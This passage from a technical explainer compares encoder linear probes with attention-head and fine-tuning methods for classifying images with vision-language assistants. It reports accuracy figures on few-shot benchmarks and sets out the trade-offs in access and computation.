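They turned this into a logistic regression that treats each class name as an extra training example and penalises weights that are far from the name's vector. With PE-Core-L, a recent image-text encoder from Meta, it averaged 87.1% on 11 datasets with one photograph per class, 89.4% with four and 91.4% with 16. With an older CLIP encoder, it reached 71.1% with one photograph and 81.4% with 16. The encoder matters more than the method, since other published methods hardly improved on this probe when they used the same features. Once the features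 are stored, training takes about 0.1 seconds per dataset on a consumer graphics card.

Ten of the 11 datasets are also among the 12 that de Senneville and colleagues used. On those ten, PE-Core-L averaged at least 88.3% with four photographs per class, a lower bound that assumes it scored 100% on the eleventh, ImageNet. Qwen2-VL's best head method, which also used four photographs per class and the names, averaged 84.8% on the same ten. PE-Core-L is newer than Qwen2-VL's encoder, so this doesn't show that Qwen2-VL's language model loses information, and the heads of a newer assistant might do better. But a good encoder is the better starting point for someone who only wants the category.

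| Method | Class names | Labelled data | Access needed | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scores | Not needed | 16 photographs per class | Scores for the whole vocabulary | One pass through the assistant |
| Attention heads | Optional, but useful | 4 to 20 photographs per class | Output of each head | One pass through the assistant |
| Fine-tuned layers | In the training answers | 75,000 or more questions per task in the document study | All weights | A normal written answer |
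| Encoder probe | Optional, and most useful with few photographs | 1 to 16 photographs per class | None to the assistant | One pass through the encoder |

Every method except the fine-tuned assistant can output only the classes it was fitted to, so a probe for 15 dog breeds will label a wolf as one of those breeds.

The assistant's internals are more useful when the category depends on the question. De Senneville and colleagues placed photographs of birds and aircraft side by side and looked for the attention heads that best separated the bird species and the aircraft types. In their example, the head chosen for birds attended to the bird and the one chosen for aircraft attended to the plane. A single vector from an encoder describes both objects regardless of the question. Mitra and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two approaches on NaturalBench, which asks about small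 differences between similar images. LLaVA-OneVision's heads answered all four questions in a group correctly 35.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a classifier on SigLIP's joined image and text vectors.

An encoder probe is also the only one of these methods that works alongside a closed assistant, because it doesn't need the assistant's weights or scores. A user can put the predicted name into the question so the assistant can use what it knows about the species, as LLaVA-1.5 did on ImageWikiQA. But the prediction has to be reliable, because a wrong name could mislead the assistant as badly as the false hints about aircraft misled LLaVA-1.5.
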